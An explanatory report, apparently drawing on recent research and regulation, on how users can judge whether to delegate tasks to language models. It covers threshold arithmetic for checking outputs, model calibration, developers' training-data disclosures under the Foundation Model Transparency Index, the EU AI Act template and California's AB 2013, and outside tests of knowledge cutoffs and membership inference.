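# What users can know about a language model's training data, reasoning and domain coverage, and how this affects task delegation

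## Deciding whether to hand a task to a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including code, by continuing from the text it receives. People use them to draft contracts, fix software, summarise research and answer questions they would once have taken to a colleague. Delegation means giving a model a task and acting on the result, with or without checking it first. The user is whoever decides to delegate, whether a person in a chat window, a developer whose software calls the model, or an organisation that buys access for its staff. Users generally decide knowing little about what the model learned from, how it arrives at its answers, or how good it is at the subject.

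### Where a model's abilities come from

Developers build a language model in stages. They first collect and filter text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model predicts the text that comes next in billions or trillions of examples, while an algorithm adjusts its internal connections to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, people or automated graders score the model's outputs, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a variant for mathematics and code in which the reward depends on an answer that a program can verify.

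Much recent progress has come from training models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The full text of those steps is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Writing the steps helps because the model can break a problem into parts and compare candidate answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model that answered immediately chose a sugar cube and gave a fluent explanation of why it fits. A model with a reasoning trace tried pencils, candles and coffee beans, and chose coffee. The steps can therefore improve the answer, but this doesn't establish that they are faithful, the term researchers use for steps that accurately show what produced the answer.

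Abilities that come from this process are uneven, or "jagged". Models do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, and they sometimes fail at a simple task closely related to a hard one they handle well. Gaps in the data do not explain all of this. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models were given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, and were separately asked questions about the same fact in varied wordings and from both directions. The strongest models, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, could reproduce 95–98% of the facts in the original context, but failed to recall 25–33% of them when questioned without a reasoning trace. Obscure facts fared worst. Letting models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall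 directly.

A model's recall can also depend on the language of the question. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) cites evidence that leading models, when they answer without reasoning, consistently fail to recall a fact in one language if Wikipedia has it only in another. Even a user with a complete list of the training data would therefore be wrong to assume that the model can use everything on it.

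### What the user cannot see

A user may not know what data a model was trained on, how it reasoned, or its domain coverage, meaning how well its knowledge and skill extend over a given subject, language or type of task. These gaps need different remedies. The developer has records of the training data and could publish more of them, though it may have trade secrets to protect. It also has access to the model's reasoning traces, but many products show users a summary instead, usually written by a second model. Nobody has a complete record of domain coverage, so someone has to measure it task by task, and a developer's published results cover only the tasks it chose to test.

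The decision to delegate a task depends most directly on the model's domain coverage. A user who knew that a model gets 97% of Portuguese tax questions right could delegate such questions without learning anything about its training data. Information about training data and reasoning matters mostly because it may help a user estimate how well the model will do or find a mistake afterwards.

How much a user can see also depends on how they reach the model. Someone in a chat window is using a whole product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models of different sizes with web access, content processing and an interface, so the user may not know which model answered. A developer who calls a model through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) can usually pick the model version, write its instructions and rerun the same test cases whenever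 something changes. An organisation can do all of that and may also have some bargaining power, so it can ask the vendor for documents or a trial on its own files before signing a contract, though the people who sign are often not the ones who will read the outputs.

### The threshold rule

Suppose that a delegated task gains the user G if it succeeds and costs L if it fails and nobody notices, both measured against not using the model. If the chance of success is p, delegating without a check is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. That is positive when

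p > L / (G + L)

Now suppose that a check costs c and catches every failure, and that a failure the user catches costs nothing beyond the check. Delegating with a check is worth pG − c, which is positive when

p > c / G

Suppose that success on a task saves 60 minutes, an undetected failure takes 240 minutes to repair, and a check takes 20 minutes. Delegating without a check saves time on average only if p, the probability of success, is above 240/300, or 80%. Checking the output lowers that threshold to 20/60, or 33%.

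At a success rate of 85%, delegating without checking is better than doing the task by hand, but checking is better still, because it takes 20 minutes and averts an expected loss of 36 minutes (15% of 240). Checking remains worthwhile until (1 − p)L falls below c, which in this example happens at a success rate of about 92%. The user should therefore do the task by hand below 33%, delegate and check between 33% and 92%, and delegate without checking above 92%. The 80% cut-off is for people who can't check the output, such as someone who needs a letter translated into a language they can't read.

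The rule comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes its original form, in which Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. The threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting G for B and L for H gives the expression above. The paper adds that clinicians have not widely used the model, because its thresholds look implausible compared with the ones doctors actually apply. Likewise, the delegation rule describes a good decision and does not predict what people typically do.

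AI researchers apply the same arithmetic to abstention, when a model declines to answer or says it does not know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a one-point penalty makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a nine-point penalty raises that threshold to 90%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores models by an equivalent rule but notes that an incentive does not give a model an accurate estimate of its chance of success.

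In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so the threshold for accepting was 50%. The models accepted and declined more or less rationally given their own estimates of p, but those estimates were too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), coding agents predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. A user in the 60-minute example who believed the 77% would delegate and check, and would lose about seven minutes per task.

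### When checks miss errors

Real checks let some failures through. If a check catches only a share d of them, the threshold for delegating with a check becomes

p > (c + (1 − d)L) / (G + (1 − d)L)

In the example, the threshold rises from 33% to 63% if the check catches 80% of failures, and to 78% if it catches half. Below a catch rate of about 42%, the 20-minute check is never worth doing, because whenever delegation is worthwhile, delegating without the check is better.

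*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds this into a fuller model. A worker chooses whether to delegate a task and how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and the worker redoes the task by hand after catching one. The best course is always manual work, delegation without checks, or delegation with checks. The worker switches between these abruptly, so two people with almost the same skill at checking can work in quite different ways. A worker who overestimates the AI's success rate delegates too much. But the institution can lose out even when the worker's estimate is exactly right, because the two have different amounts at stake.

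In the running example, suppose an undetected failure still takes up 240 minutes of the firm's time, but only 60 of those minutes fall on the employee who delegated the task. At a success rate of 70%, the employee gains an average of 24 minutes by delegating without checking and 22 by checking, so they skip the check. The firm then loses an average of 30 minutes per task, when it would have gained 22 if the employee had checked. The employee can make this choice without being lazy or wrong about the model's success rate. An organisation that gives its staff accurate figures for p but leaves their incentives unchanged should therefore expect some of them to skip checks that would save the firm time.

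Huang and colleagues also fit their model to one clinician's readings of 38 radiology cases. Alone, the clinician fully matched the expert diagnosis in 44.7% of cases. The AI tool alone did so in 36.8%, and the clinician using the tool did so in 39.5%, taking about a third less time than without it. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only about 9% of the tool's errors. The exercise demonstrates how to estimate the model's parameters from data, and a single clinician is weak evidence, but it illustrates how weak even a professional's check can be.

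### Committing before the problems are known

So far p has been the chance of success on the task at hand, but users usually have only an average over many tasks. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats the gap between the two as the central economic problem. A language model's quality varies from task to task, whereas in ordinary markets with hidden quality the variation is between products.

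He compares the model to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres, which is safe, and 8 metres, which is not. The engineer's average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate an average of 6 would therefore be wrong to cross on the basis of the engineer's figure. Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Being able to see the pylons does help, because the walker can then use the short spans and avoid the long ones.

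The same thing happens when the results are measured in minutes. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of one kind of task and 45% of another, and a user has equal numbers of each, so the overall success rate is 70%. A user who delegates everything without checking the results loses an average of 30 minutes per task. A user who can tell the two kinds apart delegates only the first kind and gains an average of 45 minutes on each of those tasks.

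Often, though, the user has to commit before seeing any of the tasks. A developer who connects a model to a customer service queue decides once for all future requests. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out what such a commitment requires. To be willing to hand over any problem, a person must totally trust the agent. This means that if the person learns that the agent expects any quantity to be at least t, the person must come to expect that too. If their goals also differ, the difference must be very small. Hardly any real agent, human or otherwise, meets that standard.

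Delegating one kind of problem to a forecaster requires much less than adopting its probabilities. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance whenever it is certain to rain and 40% whenever it is certain not to. Nobody should adopt such inaccurate probabilities. But a person who always forecasts a 50% chance does at least as well letting this forecaster decide on a bet about rain, at any odds, as deciding for themselves.

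For a limited commitment of this sort, the user needs to compare expected results over the problems likely to come up. This makes the mix of problems as important as the model. With the 95% and 45% tasks above, unchecked delegation saves time only if more than 70% of requests are the easier kind. A developer whose test sample was 80% easy would expect to save 15 minutes per request, but would lose 15 minutes per request with the same model if live traffic were 60% easy.

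Delegation can change which options are available, an effect Herrmann and colleagues call reach. In one of their examples, Alice can open three boxes with uncertain contents, and by opening only those worth opening she averages about 0.67 a box. Bob has the same beliefs, wants and rule, but he can also open two better boxes, and he averages 1.9. Alice should let Bob do it, even though his judgment is no better than hers. Reach can also hurt if the agent's options are worse.

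### Calibration, discrimination and appropriate reliance

One way to estimate p is to ask the model. Whether its answer is useful depends on calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so that it succeeds at about 70% of the tasks it gives 70% confidence. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to the tasks it succeeds at than to the tasks it fails.

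Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and gets six right. If it gives every task a 60% chance of success, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. With the figures from the 60-minute example, the user's best option is to check all ten, for a total gain of 160 minutes. If the model instead gives 99% to the six it gets right and 95% to the four it gets wrong, it has perfect discrimination but poor calibration. A user who trusts these figures skips every check, since both are above the 92% cut-off, and loses 600 minutes. A user who has learned from experience that "95%" means failure delegates the six, does the other four by hand and gains 360 minutes. A track record can therefore make up for poor calibration, but it can't help the user tell which tasks will fail if the model gives them all 60%.

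Discrimination is therefore the scarcer property. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) measures it by the chance that a right answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Published results on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's simulation of a well-calibrated model scoring 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. At 0.85, it still meant withholding about 28%.

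Users must also decide whether to accept a model's output. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system but have to use it, or may trust it mistakenly. They reviewed 22 studies and found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance.

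Users can make a higher share of appropriate decisions without getting better at judging outputs. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI's advice was right on 75% of trials, richer displays raised that share from 61.8% to 66.9%. Participants had become more willing to follow the advice but no better at telling good advice from bad, and about two-thirds of their overrides rejected correct advice. Accepting all the advice unread would have scored 75%. The score also weighs both kinds of mistake equally, whereas in the running example accepting a failure loses 240 minutes and rejecting a success forgoes 60. A method of informing users should be shown to help them sort good outputs from bad, or at least to leave them better off after counting the time lost to each kind of mistake.

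How much such help is worth depends on whether the user can check the model's work. The model in the earlier example succeeds on 95% of one kind of task and 45% of the other. If checking is impossible, telling the two kinds apart raises the user's average gain from zero to 22.5 minutes a task. If a perfect check takes 20 minutes, the user already gains 22 minutes a task by checking everything, and telling the kinds apart adds only 4. Cutting the check to 10 minutes instead would add 10. Disclosures about training data, reasoning traces, benchmark scores and confidence figures are therefore useful here only if they improve the user's estimate of p or make checking quicker.

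## What developers publish about training data

Developers began publishing structured notes on training data after two proposals. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that anyone releasing a dataset answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses suit it. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that give a model's intended uses and its test results under different conditions. Both proposals were meant for people deciding whether to use a dataset or a model. The main law that now requires disclosure primarily serves other readers, and the resulting documents reflect this.

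While publishing information about training data was voluntary, many developers didn't do it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which only 44.2% of models had a model card.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have graded the largest developers on disclosure since 2023. The most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many uses, and most of those in the Index are language models. Thirty-four of the indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover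 its use after release.

The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled six more from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people separately scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 89.4% of them. Each company could contest its scores and supply more information, which raised the average by almost ten points. The scores cover the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

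The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 17-point drop is not a reliable measure of how much more secretive companies became, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, many of the others were stricter, and the set of companies had changed. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The nine companies with scores in both years averaged 49 in 2025, only five or six points lower than in 2024, and some of that decline could reflect the new and stricter indicators.

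Some companies did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process) but withheld it in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. IBM's score rose from 64, and that of Writer, which sells models to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

Training data was the least transparent area. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its data, including its main public datasets, its licensed sources and its use of customers' conversations. Companies met 31% of these on average. Five more cover the data's size, its mix of languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether one could reassemble it. The average for these was 15%, and eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, met none.

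The mix of subjects is the indicator closest to what a user wants to know, and exactly one company of the 13 disclosed it. That was IBM. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta gave only the size of their data. Writer gave the size and the languages, but Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the Index's scored record of the company's answers, has "Not disclosed" under subjects. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

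A company can earn a point in the Index without telling the public much. Writer earned one for explaining that it did not know the working conditions of the people who produced its data. IBM earned one on payments to data suppliers, although its contract with one of them, Webhose, forbids it to reveal the terms. Stanford's AI institute and CRFM also have partnerships with companies including IBM and Google, which is a possible conflict of interest. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that it did not affect the scores. The individual answers are public, so readers can check them.

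Two results outside the data indicators also matter for delegation. Seven of the 13 companies listed the abilities they targeted in post-training. This may be more useful than a description of the raw text, because it shows where the developer concentrated its effort. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on, so users can't tell how much of a high benchmark score comes from the model having seen the questions before.

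### What the one disclosed subject mix looks like

In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM estimates that 40% of the training documents for its Granite models concern finance and business, 10% news and politics, and 9% lifestyle. It puts code, entertainment, and education and science at 7% each, health at 6%, technology at 4%, and everything else at 10%. English makes up an estimated 80% of the material that isn't code, followed by French at 2.3% and Spanish at 2.1%.

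For a bank, the 40% is only weak evidence in Granite's favour, because IBM counted documents before breaking them into tokens and before deciding how heavily to sample each source in training. If finance documents averaged 500 words and all the others averaged 2,000, finance would supply about 14% of the words. If IBM then sampled code or science more heavily, finance's share of the training data would be smaller still.

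The categories are also broad. "Finance and business" could mean audited accounts, tax rulings or press releases, and a model trained on many press releases may still handle depreciation poorly. Writer disclosed no percentages by subject, but it did say that it told the people who labelled its financial data to identify patterns of risk, extract key business metrics and summarise complex earnings reports, and that it required them to know financial accounting. I expect this to be more informative than a subject category for a user who wants earnings reports summarised, though it doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

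### The EU training summary

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data. Developers must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published nine days before the duty began, describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". The AI Office could enforce the duty only from 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

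The template is six pages long and has three parts. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model, and names any earlier model that it modified. It then describes the training data as a whole, giving the kinds of data (text, images and so on), a size range for each, the types of content, the latest date of collection, and the languages. The size ranges are wide. The middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

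The second part covers sources, under six headings:

- **Public datasets.** The developer names the large ones and describes the rest in general terms.
- **Private datasets.** It states whether it licensed data from rightsholders or obtained other private collections.
- **Crawled websites.** It names its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), gives the collection period, and lists the sites that supplied the most content.
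- **User data.** It states whether it trained on people's use of its own products.
- **Synthetic data.** It states whether it trained on text or images that AI models generated, and which models generated them.
- **Other sources.** Anything left over goes here.

In the third part, the developer explains how it respects requests not to use material for training, and how it removes illegal content.

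The languages and types of content listed in a well-completed template may rule a model out for a user, and the latest collection date helps the user estimate the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data holds little or nothing. But developers don't have to break the data down by subject. The Act's explanatory text calls for a summary that is broad in scope rather than technically detailed, so that people with legitimate interests can exercise their rights. Those people are mainly copyright holders and individuals whose personal data may be in the training set.

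### How well developers have filled it in

Blankvoort and colleagues built a scoring system for these summaries. Each of its 242 metrics covers one small detail, such as whether the developer gave a contact address. An evaluator scores each metric 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights it by importance, and a second person verifies the result. The scores determine two grades, transparency and usefulness. Transparency combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness combines how easily people can obtain and navigate the document with how well its intended readers can understand it.

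The usefulness grade measures how well the published information helps people act on their rights. It is meant for readers such as an illustrator trying to find out whether a company copied their work, rather than someone choosing a model for a task. Bria 3.2, an image generator, scored 94.74% for usefulness partly because its developer used only licensed data, about which the template requires relatively little detail. Rightsholders have less to worry about in such a case, but users learn almost nothing about what the model does well.

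The scoring also involves considerable judgment. Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights themselves and treated optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who go beyond the minimum. They average scores over eight sections, one of which covers the document's presentation. Microsoft's file for its Phi-4 model scored 87% for transparency on presentation and zero on crawled data. The high presentation score didn't prevent it from ending up with a D and an F. Because the grades depend on these scoring choices, small differences between them shouldn't be given much weight.

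In January 2026, the team found four summaries and the Phi-4 file, which had a similar structure but a different title. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Approaching enforcement then seems to have prompted OpenAI to publish summaries. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office's powers began.

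Two of the three researchers belong to the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which keeps a running assessment online. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them with grades. A selection:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness (to rightsholders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
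| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Small and open projects get the highest grades, while the models most people use get Cs and Ds. A user who picked a model by these grades would often pick a weaker one.

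The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. Fourteen are Google's, four are IBM Granite models and two are Writer's. IBM and Writer came first and second in the Transparency Index, but the Index covers answers that companies gave to researchers in 2025, while the lab looks for a particular legal document about particular models.

The figure of 46 is preliminary and depends partly on how one reads the law. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a modified version of Luna, OpenAI might not need a second summary unless the two differ significantly. The AI Accountability Lab intends to treat such models as separate, given how capable both are (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

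The same post describes recurring faults in the summaries. They are hard to find. OpenAI, for example, put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. Google covered whole families of models with one document, even where the models differ significantly. Most developers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without stating which of its dated versions they used. No developer listed the individual websites it had crawled, although the template explicitly requires this.

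Vague wording was common too. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a given date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content. The lab objects to such phrases because a rightsholder can't tell what the company did. Anthropic's phrase is also a problem for users, because if only a little of the data is recent, the model may answer questions about last year's events poorly even though the stated date covers them.

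### A test case: Polish tax law

Suppose an accountant in Kraków is deciding whether to give a model questions about Polish tax law. It would help to know how much Polish legal text the model learned from, how recent that text was, whether the developer trained the model on tax problems, and above all how often it gets such questions right.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. An accountant who has used GPT-5.5 for months therefore needs to test Astra before assuming that GPT-5.5's track record applies to it. The summary also states that its data disclosures apply to Astra and all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so users can't rely on it to tell those releases apart.

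If OpenAI had completed every field of the template perfectly, the accountant could have learned whether the training languages included Polish, whether the content included legal documents, and when collection ended. They could also have learned that the Polish tax authority's website was among the most heavily crawled, if it was. They still would not have known how much Polish tax law the data contained or how much of it was out of date, and they would have had no estimate of p.

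The summary for Bielik, a model from the Polish open project SpeakLeash, is much more informative. Blankvoort and colleagues report that SpeakLeash used an optional comments field to explain that its dataset draws on Polish and EU legal and administrative material and includes Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. That makes Bielik an obvious candidate for a trial. But SpeakLeash built Bielik by fine-tuning a Mistral model, so much of the model's knowledge may come from data that SpeakLeash did not choose. The summary also lost points because it refers readers to separate research papers for information on its public datasets.

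The developers of Apertus, a fully open model from Switzerland, disclose more. Blankvoort and colleagues gave its list of public data sources full marks and recommended the summary as an example to other developers. Someone with the technical skill can use such a list to find the datasets and search them for a particular statute with tools for open training data. They would then know whether the data included the text, but not whether the model could recall it.

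IBM's disclosure may be the most decisive of these. The company reports that it filtered its documents to keep twelve languages, and Polish isn't one of them. Some Polish text might have remained, because IBM could not identify the language of 6.9% of the documents, but the accountant still has a good reason to leave Granite until last. Information about training data seems most useful for spotting likely weaknesses, because a missing language is stronger evidence that a model will do badly than the presence of relevant text is that it will do well.

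For a shortlist of two or three models, the accountant would learn far more from a trial than from training summaries, which could not narrow down a model's likely success rate as much. If a model got 45 out of 50 past questions right, its true success rate on similar questions would probably be between about 79% and 96%. Under the assumptions of the earlier 60-minute example, delegating and checking is worthwhile when the success rate is between 33% and 92%, so this trial result would be enough to justify it.

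### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary covers the sources or owners of the data, the number and types of data points, when the developer collected the data, and whether the datasets include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law's stated aims include helping consumers compare AI systems.

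Developers must also describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose. This is closer to what users want to know than anything in the EU template, because an honest and specific answer would connect the data to tasks. But a developer of a general-purpose assistant can truthfully write that its data helps the system understand language and answer questions, which is equally true of every competitor. The law doesn't require a breakdown by subject or any test results, so it's hard to see how a consumer could use these descriptions to compare two such systems.

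xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California in federal court in late December 2025. It argued that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets, which amounts to taking property without compensation, and that it forces companies to speak. In March 2026 the judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown in enough detail what was secret about its datasets or its methods of cleaning them. He also rejected the idea that consumers could make no use of the information. That settles little about how useful the summaries are in practice, as a law can survive such a challenge if some consumers might benefit from it.

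### The case for and against secrecy

In their responses to the Transparency Index, companies explained why they withheld information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects its competitive advantage. Google cited data poisoning as its reason for withholding information about training data. In data poisoning, an attacker plants text where a developer will collect it, in order to change how the model behaves. For computing power and model design, Google cited trade secrets and reverse engineering. The company Writer refused outsiders access to its data, citing confidentiality and security.

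Copyright is another reason, though companies have less incentive to mention it. Wan and colleagues argue that ongoing lawsuits discourage disclosure, citing the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one. A list of crawled sites could give a rightsholder evidence for a claim, which critics see as a reason to require the list. The AI Accountability Lab notes that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, yet Anthropic's summaries contain no information about which sites it scraped.

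The main reply to the trade-secret argument is that some companies disclose a great deal and stay in business. IBM met all 34 of the indicators on what goes into a model, including every one on data, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' own choices largely explain the variation. IBM's example shows that disclosure is possible, but not that it would do as little harm to OpenAI's business as to IBM's. IBM sells to businesses that want reassurance about legal risk, so openness helps it win customers. It also estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, and a company that spends far more on a leading model may have more to lose by revealing how it chose its data.

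Customers' needs explain part of the pattern. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored, on average, about five times as many points on these 34 indicators as the other nine. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, and it may have lawyers and engineers who can read a list of data sources. Wan and colleagues suggest that consumers are less able to use such information to choose a model, which gives companies that depend on consumers less reason to publish it.

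The security argument has some force when a developer relies on a small, obscure website that an attacker could easily alter. It is weaker for the largest sources, such as Wikipedia, because people can guess that a language model was trained on them without seeing a training summary. Wan and colleagues also note that Anthropic and Google, which both invoke security elsewhere, disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that disclosure.

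Much of this dispute concerns details that matter little to a user deciding whether to delegate a task. Rightsholders need the names of websites and datasets, and competitors would want the exact proportions and filtering methods. The accountant in Kraków would benefit more from knowing the rough share of the data in each language, the date by which most of it had been collected, and the kinds of task the developer trained for. Publishing this information would reveal much less to competitors and little that litigants could use.

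## What outside tests reveal about training data

The accountant in Kraków can learn about a model's training data without waiting for developers to publish more. Outsiders can estimate when a model's knowledge of a subject ends, test whether a particular text was in the training data, search the data of the few models whose developers release all of it, or ask the model. The first method helps most with delegation.

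### Estimating when a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually state a single knowledge cutoff for a whole model, but Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data* that the actual cutoff can vary by source. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured the perplexity of each version under several open models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so it should be lowest for the version closest to what the model learned from. They called the month with the lowest perplexity the effective cutoff.

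For models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, the method correctly identified March 2020. For models trained on RedPajama, it identified mid-2019, even though the developers had included a copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia pages in it were versions from before 2023. Web archives contain many old copies, and the software that removes duplicates misses many of them. A user could therefore get tax advice based on the 2022 rules from a model with a stated cutoff in 2023.

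The perplexity method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models. Dated questions avoid this problem. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that people could not reliably have answered in advance, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024. A second model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and a statistical procedure detected dates when the average grade dropped. xAI's Grok 4 averaged about 1.7 until a drop in late 2024, which fits xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, most of a year before the stated cutoff.

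A drop doesn't always mark the end of the training data. Some models learn in post-training to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if their data covers those events. Claude Sonnet 4 had drops in February 2023 and December 2024, and Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these may correspond to separate phases of training. But at least a dozen models in their results, from nine developers, had a drop in February 2023, so it seems more likely that the questions became harder at that point or that something changed in the web text all these developers use.

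The estimate also depends on the subject. On news, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had its last drop in September 2023. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested the same model on American economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021. An analyst who relied on Meta's stated cutoff of December 2023 would overestimate the model's coverage of these facts by about two and a half years. This may be because far fewer web pages repeat a monthly inflation figure than report a celebrity's death. GPT-5's accuracy on the same facts held up until the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff.

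*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) ran such an audit on 15 models using macroeconomic questions, at $19–30 for a mid-priced commercial model, and found effective cutoffs up to eight months earlier than the developers' dates. Effective cutoffs can also be later than developers' dates. For V4-Flash, *Re-Search* (2026) compares Jia's estimate of July 2025 with DeepSeek's training summary, which puts the collection of some of the data no later than about May 2025. For Qwen3.6-35B, whose developer gives no date, *Re-Search* could list only Jia's estimate of December 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats only the release date as a strict upper limit on the cutoff, and notes that hidden instructions added to a product later can supply information from after the model's release.

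An out-of-date answer may give no sign that it is out of date. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL needed attention, it relied on older, less protective American limits. It did not mention that the EU had set that level as its limit in February 2024.

The accountant could test the model in an afternoon by listing dated changes to Polish tax rates and thresholds and asking about each with web search switched off. If the answers are right up to 2024 and wrong afterwards, the accountant knows to supply the current text of the law. This test is more useful than the stated cutoff because it measures the model's knowledge of Polish tax specifically.

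### Testing for a particular text

Membership inference means trying to work out whether a given text was in a model's training data. Training makes a model better at predicting its training text, so the tester measures the model's prediction error on the given text and treats a low error as a sign of membership. But bland, repetitive text gets a low error whether or not it was in the training data. One common correction is to compare the error with how much an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the text.

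Researchers usually score these tests by the chance that a text from the training data ranks above one from outside it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the tests barely beat guessing in most settings. One reason they give is that models go over their huge training datasets only a few times, so a single text leaves little trace. The other is that unseen text often shares a lot with text the model has seen, which blurs the boundary between the two.

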